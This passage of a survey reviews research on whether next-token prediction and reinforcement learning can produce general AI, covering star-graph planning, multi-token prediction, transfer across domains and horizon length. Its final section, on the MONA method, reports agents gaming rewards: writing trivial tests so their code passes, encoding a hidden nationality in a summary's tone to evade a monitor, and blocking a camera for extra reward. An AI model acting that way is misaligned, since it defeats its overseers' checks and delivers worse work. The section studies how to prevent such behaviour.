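| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 8.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

With ordinary next-token training, none of the networks did better than picking an arm at random, which succeeds 1 time in d on a graph with d arms. They had learned the cheat. When the researchers supplied a random first step, the networks nearly always followed that arm to its end, wherever the goal was, except on the graph with 20 arms, where they struggled even to fit the training data. Compounding errors contributed little to the failure, since the small transformer stayed accurate even on paths of 40 nodes when it was given the correct first step.

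Writing the path in reverse, from the goal to the centre, removes the difficult choice. All three networks then scored at least 96%, except that the small transformer and Mamba still failed on graphs with 20 arms. In another variant, called "teacherless" training, the researchers replaced the correct earlier steps with placeholders, so the model had nothing to copy from and had to predict the whole path at once. GPT-2 Large solved most of the graphs with short arms this way. It learned the nodes nearest the goal first, which suggests that it was working backwards. The small transformer solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none.

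These results are compatible with the chain rule, which guarantees that an accurate next-token predictor exists but not that training will find it. The networks had all the information they needed, since they learned the task easily when the same path was given in reverse. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the task as a counterexample to the claim that next-token prediction is sufficient to learn any task. It is a good counterexample if the claim covers text in any order, but it doesn't refute the in-principle claim, which requires only that some supply of text would work.

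Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same failure occurs with stories. A novelist may decide, for example, that a traitor is really a double agent before writing the betrayal. A model sees the betrayal and the clues before it has to predict the explanation, so it can rely on simple deduction. It may never learn that the novelist planned the betrayal around the secret. They have not tested this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure affects ordinary text.

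### Predicting several tokens ahead

A milder remedy is multi-token prediction. The model still sees the correct text so far, but at each position it predicts the next k tokens instead of one. The loss at position t is

−(1/k)[log P_1(x_(t+1)) + log P_2(x_(t+2)) + ... + log P_k(x_(t+k))]

Each P_i depends on the tokens x_1 to x_t and comes from a separate output layer. After training, the model uses only the first output layer and generates one token at a time as usual. In the star graph, the second output layer has to predict the 9 before the 3 appears in the input, so looking up the link from 3 is no longer enough.

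In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With 500,000 examples, models trained to predict two tokens ahead reached 100% accuracy, while those trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50%.

Blocking the cheat only partly explains why multi-token training does better. The researchers also tested both methods on a binary tree, where the path forks at every node, so the previous step never determines the next one. Next-token training began to work on the tree as the data and the network grew, but multi-token training still did better in most settings. It also did better on two harder kinds of puzzle. In 3-SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions. Accuracy was 10.4% with next-token training, 28.2% when the model was trained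 to predict two tokens, and 87.5% with seven. In Countdown, which asks for a way to combine given numbers into a target number, going from one token to seven raised accuracy only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

To find the mechanism, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on paths of three nodes. The model must find the goal and then the node that leads to it. In next-token training, the signals for the two layers are entangled, so neither layer learns its part easily. With two-token prediction, the extra output reads directly from the first layer and must predict the goal, which trains that layer to find it. The second layer can then learn to find the preceding node. They saw similar attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer on larger graphs. Their proof shows how looking ahead can help but not how much it helps in practice, since Bachmann and Nagarajan expect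 an ordinary model to learn a three-node path easily without it.

Huang and colleagues name DeepSeek-V3 among the leading models that use multi-token prediction. R1-Zero started from the base version of DeepSeek-V3, so its success is not evidence of what next-token prediction can do on its own.

Training a model to predict more than one token ahead can also teach it false links. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained a very small linear model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. With two-token prediction, the model strengthened a link from A to D that never occurred in the data, because C and D both lead to E. In larger networks, the same training objective makes the internal representations of positions with a shared future more alike. This helps the network represent where it is heading but can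 encourage illegal shortcuts. The researchers reduced the problem by adding loss terms that keep each predicted internal state close to the one the model actually reaches.

### Tasks with many good answers

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) designed four small tasks that, unlike star graphs, have many right answers, as does a request for a new joke or research idea. In one, a model learns a hidden graph in which each parent node has several children, and must then write two children followed by the parent they share. They compare this to the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The riddle's author has to think of the punchline before the question, even though the punchline comes last.

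Picking the parent first requires knowing only which children belong to it. A next-token model learns to write one child and then another child of the same parent, so it has to learn which children occur together. With 100 parents of 50 children each, the number of facts to learn rises from 5,000 to about 250,000. The model predicts the parent last, when it has already seen both children, so learning this easy prediction doesn't train it to choose the parent in advance.

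The researchers scored each model by the fraction of its outputs that were valid, absent from the training data and different from one another. They trained a Gemma model with two billion weights either on next tokens alone or on a mixture of next-token and teacherless training. The mixture raised the score nearly fivefold on the two tasks that involved finding connections in a graph. The next-token version lost points mainly by repeating training examples. Diffusion models, which start with fully masked text and fill it in over several passes, scored up to five times as high as next-token transformers of similar size.

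This result is weaker than the star-graph result because next-token training did learn these tasks, only less efficiently. Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as the training set grows. When they tested the methods on summarizing news articles, multi-token training made the larger models' summaries only slightly more varied. They did not test reinforcement learning or written reasoning, but they doubt a model could find original ideas efficiently by writing out every candidate.

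### Planning within a sentence

A network trained only on star graphs can learn planning only from those graphs, whereas a language model is trained on many kinds of text. In theory, next-token training rewards a model for using the noun it expects, such as "apple", to choose the article before it, "an". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested whether the Qwen-3 models do this. They count a model's behaviour as planning only if an internal representation of a later word both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words that come before it.

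One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which calls for "an accountant". The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights always chose "a". Accuracy on the "an" cases rose with size and passed 80% only at 14 billion. The researchers also separated the models' internal activity into components that respond to particular concepts, and found that one for "accountant" was active before the model wrote the article. Switching off such components made a correct "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly chosen "a", amplifying them fivefold made "an" much more likely, even in the models with four and eight billion weights.

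Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen recount a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues of couplets written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey's team suppressed that representation, the whole line changed to one about hunger being a powerful habit. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same kind of planning in Qwen-3, using 985 opening lines. The larger models rhymed more than half the time, but Hanna and Ameisen found little sign that the coming rhyme shaped the words before it.

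Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 models from four families, including Qwen-3, by altering the models' internal activity at a single point near the end of a couplet's first line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as the end. They report such effects in models with as few as one billion weights and call implicit planning a universal mechanism.

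The results of Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, are closer to those of Hanna and Ameisen. In the larger models of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. They then replaced that activity to test whether the models used it. This redirected the rhyme in 63% of attempts with Gemma-3-27B, but almost never with the other models, which had up to 70 billion weights. Those models instead retrieved the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they used it.

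These findings conflict less than the conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues steered models at either the line break or the word before it, whichever had more effect. If most models keep using that word as they write the next line, steering there may be much like changing the word in the prompt. That would show that the required sound influences the whole line, but not that the model has formed a plan. Strong steering may also bring out mechanisms too weak to affect the output on their own, such as those Hanna and Ameisen found in models that chose the wrong article. The evidence that models choose a particular word and build a phrase towards it comes mainly from larger models.

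### Deeper plans and written reasoning

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tests the star graph again with larger models. The models had to give only the first node after the centre, so there were no later tokens to copy, and the researchers trained each model on arms of a single length. A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead but failed at four. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o reached five steps after further training on the task. GPT-5.4, from March 2026, reached seven with its reasoning switched off and worked examples in the prompt, though the researchers could not train it further.

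These figures are generous because a model passes at a given depth if it does detectably better than chance with at least one number of arms. The researchers present the small transformer's success as contradicting Bachmann and Nagarajan's report of complete failure, but the two studies agree where they overlap. The shortest arms in the earlier study had four nodes beyond the centre, and the new small transformer also failed at that depth.

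Much of the difficulty is in discovering the method. Training directly on arms of six, seven or eight steps never worked, yet some models trained on shorter arms could handle up to eight steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also cite a 2025 study by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers trained on a mix of short and long searches learned to look at least 15 steps ahead. The short searches let the network learn one step of the method, which it could then repeat.

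Written reasoning removes most of the limit. When Xu, Jettkant and Ruis trained models to write out the path backwards from the goal before answering, the models solved graphs 20 steps deep after only 20 training updates. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of dependent steps before it produces a token. Each intermediate result it writes becomes part of its input, and the next pass through the layers can build on it, so a model that writes 20 steps gets at least 20 passes.

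As in Malach's theorem, the written steps also made learning easier, but the researchers had to supply them, whereas R1-Zero found its own.

In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden plans in models that reason in writing. They trained small add-on networks to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity at each point in its reasoning, across 12 sets of problems. One problem was to say whether a digit appears an even or odd number of times in a list. The add-on networks did no better than chance until the model had counted the last digit, when their accuracy rose above 90%. On easier questions, they could roughly predict the answer from early activity. The failure to find a plan on the counting problem doesn't prove that there was none, but it fits the other evidence that models need their written steps on problems like this. The depth limit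 is therefore a serious problem for a model that must answer at once, but much less so for a reasoning model.

### How many training tasks produce a general method

Saparov's mixture of short and long searches shows that the range of training examples can determine what a network learns. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this directly in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task was a hidden rule that multiplies each number in a list, x, by a fixed weight and adds up the results, plus some random noise, to give a single number, y. The researchers trained a transformer on sequences of x and y that followed one rule, so that it learned to predict each y from the pairs before it. They varied the number of different rules in the training data.

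Suppose a model is trained only on the rules y = 2x and y = 5x, and then given examples of y = 3x. If it only retrieves rules from training, it will treat y = 2x with some noise as the most likely rule and predict about 20 when x is 10. If it has learned to fit a line to examples, it will predict about 30.

Raventós and colleagues found a threshold in the number of different rules a transformer had to see in training before it could solve new ones. Below the threshold, it compared the examples with the rules it had seen. Above it, the transformer behaved much like ridge regression, a standard method of line-fitting that favours small weights. Brown and colleagues had left open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or only recognised familiar ones. In this small setting, training to predict the next value could produce either behaviour, depending on the variety of the data.

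A predictor tested only on its training rules does best by recalling them. A transformer that reached the lowest possible training loss would therefore have kept recalling them. The trained transformer could solve new rules because it had departed from the ideal predictor for its training data, so a lower training loss does not always mean a more general system.

All the new rules came from the same family as the training rules, so the experiment shows generality only within one kind of problem, as with AdA in XLand. It also gives no way to calculate a threshold for language, because nobody can count the tasks in a large collection of text or say where one ends and another begins.

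## Experiments on transfer and episode length in reinforcement learning

In Raventós and colleagues' experiment, next-value prediction produced a general method only when the training data contained enough different rules. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards raises a similar question about generalization, because developers can check answers automatically in some subjects, such as mathematics, but not in many others. If training with rewards in one subject improves a model in the rest, a large set of mathematics problems could bring it much closer to being a general system. Otherwise, developers must build new episodes for each kind of work.

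### Training on mathematics and testing elsewhere

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 publicly available reasoning models. Most of the models that did well at mathematics failed to transfer their gains to other subjects. The training method was the best predictor of transfer. Models trained with reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other abilities, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning (here, next-token training on worked solutions) often lost some of them.

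These models differed in many other ways, so the researchers also ran a controlled comparison. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model with 14 billion weights, on the same mathematics questions. One copy learned to predict solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the wrong solutions filtered out. Another, trained with the same algorithm as DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right. The table gives the percentage each copy got right.

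| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
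| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

The copy trained by reward improved on every test, although it was trained only on mathematics. The supervised copy's scores fell on six of the eight tests outside mathematics.

Some of the base model's scores are suspiciously low. It scored 10% on CoQA, while the much older GPT-3 scored 81.5 without any examples, though on a more forgiving measure. The low score probably reflects badly formed answers more than poor reading, so part of the apparent transfer may come from learning to answer in the expected way.

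The experiment also does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the supervised copy learned from another model's writing and the other copy learned from its own. Huan and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning changed the model's token probabilities far more than reinforcement learning did, even on tasks unrelated to mathematics. Reinforcement learning mainly changed the ranking of logical words such as "but" and "so", and it may have done less damage only because it changed the model less.

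The advantage of reward over imitation has held up in at least one later test. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models, including one with four billion weights, that learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The models also improved on general mathematics and knowledge tests that were not in their training data, and this gain came during the reinforcement learning stage, not the earlier imitation stage.

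### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

A wider study gives a less encouraging picture of transfer. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, assembled Guru, a collection of 92,000 problems with automatic checks in six domains:

- mathematics
- programming
- science
- logic, including grid puzzles and puzzles about who lives in which house
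- simulation, which means predicting what a program will output, or what input it received, without running it
- questions about tables of data

Researchers took 3,000 problems from each of six domains, trained a separate copy of Qwen2.5 on each set, and tested every copy in all six domains. They did this with both the seven-billion-weight and 32-billion-weight versions of the model.

The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when the training problems came from another domain. They improved much less at logic, simulation and table problems unless they trained on them directly. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes. Transfer also depended on difficulty within a domain. Training on other subjects helped with easy programming exercises but did little for hard ones. It did almost nothing for the hardest tasks, such as the abstract grid puzzles of ARC-AGI.

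Cheng and colleagues suggest that pretraining explains the pattern. Qwen2.5's pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring those abilities out, whereas in the less familiar domains the model had to learn something new. They did not vary the pretraining, so this is a hypothesis, but a later result fits it well. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that small models trained on ordinary chat requests, with a reward model scoring their responses, gained nearly as much in mathematics and programming as models trained on mathematics with an automatic check. The models can't have learned much mathematics from chat requests, so they presumably had most of the ability already.

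Transfer in the other direction was weaker. The same study found that progress on open-ended requests depended on a reward model, and that an automatic checker soon stopped producing gains, regardless of the prompts. DeepSeek had also needed reward models to turn R1-Zero into a broadly useful assistant.

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) took models that were each trained on one of four domains and tested them on the other three. The trained model beat the base model in nine of the 12 combinations. Training on mathematics helped in every other domain, but mathematics was the hardest domain to improve by training on another, and training on database queries helped it least. These comparisons use a minimum accuracy guaranteed by a statistical theorem, and a model's actual accuracy can be much higher.

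If transfer is patchy, a developer can train on every domain. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model on all 18,000 problems together, it did about as well in each domain as the specialist for that domain, and sometimes better, so the domains did not seem to interfere with one another. Scores differed much more between models trained on the full collection and models trained mainly on mathematics or science. On the house puzzles, the Guru model with seven billion weights scored 39.4 out of 100, and none of three rival models of that size scored more than 1.

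Two of the tests, IFEval and LiveBench, lay outside the six domains. On these, the smaller Guru model scored slightly below a rival trained mostly on science and mathematics problems. The larger Guru model led its rivals by 5.5 points on LiveBench but by only 0.2 on IFEval. Broad training therefore helped mostly in the domains it included. This is the pattern to expect from a method that is good at adding domains one by one, and it is weaker evidence of a general system.

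Harder training problems can reduce transfer. Cheng and colleagues trained the smaller model for 200 steps on either a full range of mathematics problems or mainly hard ones. The hard problems raised its score on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on easy programming exercises was 73.1% instead of 82.3%.

### Whether reward adds abilities or sharpens them

A model that scores higher after reinforcement learning may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these possibilities by allowing each model many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the proportion of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability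 p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of two problems. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt has risen from 5% to 45%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

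Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems that involve diagrams. They compared models from several families, with 7 to 32 billion weights, before and after reinforcement learning. They trained the model for diagrams themselves and used models that other researchers had trained for mathematics and programming. The starting models for mathematics were base models, while those for programming and diagrams had already had some further training. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights scored about nine points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

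Some of the base model's correct answers could be lucky guesses. Answers in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They could clearly judge the base model's reasoning on six such problems from the 2024 examination, and five of the six had at least one sound solution. Results were similar in programming, where passing a whole set of tests by guesswork is nearly impossible.

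The researchers also followed one model through training. Its single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the proportion it could solve in 256 attempts fell. Six reinforcement learning algorithms gave similar results. They conclude that current methods make a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach but do not give it new ways of reasoning.

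Distillation, in which a smaller model learns to predict a stronger model's written solutions, did better on this measure. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. So next-token training extended the range of problems a model could solve, while reinforcement learning did not. But the solutions came from a teacher that had itself learned by reinforcement learning, and this kind of training can damage other abilities, as it did in Huan and colleagues' supervised copy.

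### Replies and results in larger models

One reply is that Yue and colleagues' models had not trained for long enough. Cheng and colleagues cite ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, in which a model learned strategies through prolonged reinforcement learning that its base model did not produce even after extensive sampling. This happened mainly in domains where the base model was weak. Yue and colleagues had left open whether much more training would change their result.

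Cheng and colleagues repeated the many-attempts test with the Guru models. On the mathematics examination, the base model with seven billion weights caught up with its reinforcement-trained version at 64 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The base model with 32 billion weights did not catch up at any number of attempts they tested. On the house puzzles, which the models had probably seldom seen in pretraining, reinforcement learning extended the range of problems that models of both sizes could solve, and the larger model kept improving with more attempts after the smaller one levelled off.

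Model size alone doesn't explain the disagreement, because Yue and colleagues also tested models with 32 billion weights and found that the base models overtook the trained ones. The two groups used different training data and sampling settings. Cheng and colleagues show that a trained model does better over many attempts with settings that make its answers more varied. Yue and colleagues tried matching the variety of the two models' answers, but the trained model still fell behind.

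Newer work suggests that both sides are partly right. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve others that the base model could solve. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as a model gains new ones. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised its total above the base model's on difficult tests.

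A model can fail a problem 256 times in a row and still be able to solve it. If it solves the problem once in 500 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and a 40% chance of solving it at least once when the same test is repeated, which would look like a gain. Some of the new solutions may be luck of this kind, though luck alone could not explain a rise in the total.

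*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the findings. A long solution requires many correct steps, and their probabilities multiply. If a problem needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in a million attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 90% per step, it will succeed about 12% of the time. The model can then solve a problem it almost always failed before, even though reward only made it more reliable at steps it already knew.

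The losses may be avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) tested a training method that protects the ability to solve problems the base model solves only occasionally. Most of the method's advantage came from preserving that ability. The evidence covers one family of models and two mathematics tests. A 2026 survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, concludes that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's choices on problems it can already solve and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

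The claim that these objectives suffice in practice depends less than it first appears on whether reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only sharpens existing ones. An ability that shows up once in a million attempts is useless, so making it reliable is a real gain. But the results imply that the breadth of the final system depends heavily on pretraining. The controlled comparisons used models with at most 32 billion weights. Transfer between domains was uneven across that range, and base models did not always catch up. None of these experiments shows what happens at the scale of GPT-6 Astra, where developers can apply far more reinforcement learning to far more domains.

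### What a longer horizon might cost

Nearly all of these experiments used episodes of a single answer. Jobs such as running a business or a research programme take much longer to show results, and training on them could be very expensive. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra included this possibility in her "biological anchors" framework, which uses the human brain as a guide to how much computing power would be needed to train transformative AI. She supposed that training cost grows in proportion to the effective horizon length, roughly the amount of experience a learner needs in order to tell whether a change in its behaviour was for the better. In simplified form,

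training compute = compute per second of experience × seconds per sample × number of samples

Suppose a model needs 10 billion samples and uses 10^13 calculations per second of experience. If judging an action takes one second of experience, training takes 10^23 calculations and about 317 years of experience, which a developer could spread over many copies running at once. If judging an action takes a day, training takes 86,400 times as much of both, or nearly 10^28 calculations and 27 million years of experience.

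The effective horizon can be much shorter than the task. A programmer may take a day to write a piece of software but learn within seconds that a line contains an error. The hypothesis implies that a long task requires a huge amount of training only when the learner gets no informative feedback before the task ends and needs as many long samples as it would have needed short ones.

### Testing the horizon hypothesis

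*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) tested the first part of the idea in a deliberately simple setting. At each step, an agent sees a random handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset, and receives a reward of 1 if it labels the digit correctly. Its answer doesn't affect which digit comes next, so the ideal method would credit each answer only with its own reward.

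The researchers instead made the training algorithm credit each answer with later rewards as well, using the discount factor

γ = 1 − 2/(h + 1)

where h is the horizon length. When h is 1, γ is 0 and only the immediate reward counts. When h is 256, γ is about 0.992, so a correct answer can get the blame for mistakes on dozens of later digits. The task stays the same, but the training signal becomes noisier.

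They showed mathematically that, for a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, the variance of the signal is approximately

A + B(h + 1/h − 2)

Here A is the noise inherent in the task and B measures the noise from giving credit to the wrong actions. (In full, both are matrices, with one row and column for each weight.) Averaging over more samples reduces the noise, so the number of samples needed should rise in proportion to it. If A is 100 and B is 1, lengthening the horizon from 1 to 16 raises the number needed by about 15%, while going from 10,000 to 20,000 nearly doubles it. Lengthening a short horizon therefore requires few extra samples, and the number needed becomes roughly proportional to the horizon h only once the noise from misassigned credit dominates.

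The experiments agreed with this prediction fairly well. Hilton and colleagues counted how many digits the agent had to see before it was 99% accurate, for horizons h from 1 to 256 and networks of many sizes. The count rose almost linearly with h. The fit was worse for short horizons and large networks, and at the shortest horizons the count fell slightly as h rose, which they attribute to poorly chosen training settings. A longer horizon mainly multiplied the amount of training a network of a given size needed, and had less effect on how quickly that amount grew with network size.

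This supports Cotra's assumption for one factor that increases the resources training needs, but the setting leaves out two features that matter in real tasks. The agent never has to explore, because every answer immediately earns its own reward, and its actions have no delayed consequences, so a long horizon only makes learning harder. Hilton and colleagues caution that in other tasks γ sets only an upper limit on the effective horizon, which may also grow during training as the agent moves on to skills whose results take longer to appear.

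They also trained agents on three simple video games and a one-on-one version of Dota 2. Using computing power efficiently meant giving a network of a given size about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task with a horizon of 1. Dota 2's longer horizon could explain much of that difference, but so could its greater complexity. They roughly estimate that the agents needed 100 to 1,000 times as much Dota 2 experience as a person to reach the same level. They expect the gap to be smaller for pretrained models, since these agents started with random weights.

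Forecasts from such curves remain risky because the average return often rises unevenly. In one of the shooting games, for example, reaching a score of 10 takes skill at aiming and dodging, but going from 10 to 20 takes little more. Hilton and colleagues avoided the problem by measuring performance as the least computing power that would produce the same score. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) found that a rating similar to those used in chess could be extrapolated to larger training runs, but the average return could not. The study argues that no such scaling law exists for arbitrary environments and criticises earlier work for not checking whether its formulas predicted new results.

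### Longer tasks for language-model agents

On long tasks, language-model agents may succeed too rarely to learn, a problem that the digit experiment removed. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which an agent takes many turns and receives a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. If the agent gets each of 10 steps right 90% of the time and can't recover from errors, it succeeds in 35% of episodes. With 100 steps, it succeeds about once in 38,000 episodes, and each episode takes ten times as long, so most training teaches it nothing. The amount of training needed to reach the first success grows exponentially with the number of steps, much faster than the linear growth in the digit experiment.

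An agent that starts with higher accuracy succeeds much more often. At 99% accuracy per step, LeCun's formula gives a 37% chance of completing the 100-step task, so the agent has plenty of successes to learn from. *Elastic Horizon* proposes adjusting the length of the interaction to the agent's current competence instead of always allowing the maximum. XLand's task filter similarly matched tasks to the agent's current ability.

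Pretraining also undermines the assumption that a learner needs as many long samples as short ones. DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed only about 5.3 million responses to reach its final score in mathematics, because pretraining had already taught it most of what it needed through single-token predictions, each of which takes little compute. The same number of day-long episodes would add up to about 14,500 years of experience, which 100,000 copies of a model working at once could gather in 53 days. That would be expensive, but 14,500 years is far less than the 27 million years in the earlier example.

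This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has shown that 5.3 million episodes would be enough for day-long work. It also assumes that the work can run in parallel and that its outcome is clear by the end of the day. Copies of an agent can practise programming this way, but they cannot make a clinical trial finish sooner, and the effect of a decision on a company's reputation may take years to appear. Horizon length therefore remains a serious obstacle where feedback depends on slow events in the world. For tasks that a computer can run and check, it has been less of an obstacle than the simplest version of the hypothesis implies.

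### Learning without resets

Besides having a shorter horizon than a continuing task, episodic training returns the agent to a fresh starting point after each episode, which helps it learn. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) examined what happens without these resets.

The researchers built four tasks on a small grid and took a fifth from an existing collection. In one, the agent had to gather lettuce and carrots and combine them into a salad. In the others, it hunted deer, looked for food while avoiding predators, made an axe from materials carried by workers, or collected food and avoided poison. In the episodic version, the environment reset when the agent finished the task or after 200 steps. In the other version, the environment never reset. The agent normally received a reward only for completing the task. The researchers then tested every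 agent on the same 100 tasks, all with resets, and repeated the training with ten random starting points.

Agents without resets did worse on all the tasks. On salad-making, they solved none of the test tasks, compared with 12% for agents with resets. The agents without resets often got stuck in corners or in places with no ingredients. A reset moves an agent out of such a place at the start of the next episode, even if the agent does nothing. Without resets, an agent that hasn't yet learned to do anything useful may stay there indefinitely and collect no new experience worth learning from.

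Two changes to the environment helped. The first, environment shaping, made early success easier. In the hunting task, for example, some deer were tame and walked towards the agent. As the agent caught them, only deer that fled remained, so the task became harder by itself. In salad-making, the ingredients at first grew nearby. Agents trained this way did better on the original tasks than agents given extra reward for approaching or picking up the right objects. Such rewards could distort what the agent learned.

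The second change was to let more things happen without the agent's involvement. Deer moved about at random, or vegetables appeared more often in new places. This raised the success rate of agents without resets from 0% to 70%, although the researchers had expected it to look like a harder task. With both resets and a changing environment, agents reached 95%. Random events brought new situations to an agent that was stuck, much as a reset would. Too much change was harmful because it left the agent little chance to learn to carry out a plan. An algorithm that rewards exploration did not have the same effect on the axe-making task.

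These results show that a reset gives a learner a wide range of experience, and that an environment can sometimes provide this in other ways. People work in such an environment, where other people and events constantly interrupt them. The results do not show that resets are necessary for learning. The agents were small networks that a single computer could train in under an hour, and a pretrained model would probably not stay stuck in a corner.

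The experiment also doesn't test whether training without resets produces a more general agent, because all the tests were short episodes of the same task. It is better evidence of how hard training on a continuing task is than of what such training would achieve. Very long training has other difficulties, including loss of plasticity, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn.

### A one-step objective with an overseer's foresight

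At the opposite extreme from a continuing task, an objective can count only the next reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) examines whether such an objective can still produce behaviour that serves long-term goals. Its purpose is safety, because an agent that optimizes over many steps may find a plan that earns a high reward in a way its designers would not want and may not notice.

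Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that leads to the largest total of present and future rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, instead favours the action a in state s that maximizes

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The overseer judges the action without seeing what it leads to. Later rewards don't affect the score training gives the current action, so the training horizon is one step.

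Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Thorough tests earn 0.8 now, and the program that follows will probably earn 0.6. Trivial tests also earn 0.8, but almost any program passes them, so the program will earn 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because their total is 1.8 rather than 1.4. With MONA, the second reward doesn't count towards the first action. If the overseer adds 0.1 for thoroughness, the agent learns to write thorough tests.

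The first of three experiments used almost exactly this task, with a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent. Another model scored whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward rose while its programs did badly on a hidden set of proper tests. The agent trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

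In the second experiment, the same type of model assessed invented loan applications in two steps. It first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then made a decision using only the rewritten text. In the training data, nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, whereas the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary, making a Welsh applicant's finances sound promising and those of an otherwise identical English applicant sound doubtful. Changing only the nationality changed this agent's decisions but not those of the MONA agent, which scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.

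The third experiment used a simple grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent was supposed to push one box into the hole, and the episode ended when the camera detected it there. By blocking the camera with a box, the agent could push both boxes in and collect two rewards. Agents with a long optimization horizon learned this trick, but the one-step agent did not. The one-step agent's approval scores came from a policy that already did the task properly. With random errors added to those scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably. Even with large errors, some horizons gave good performance without the trick.

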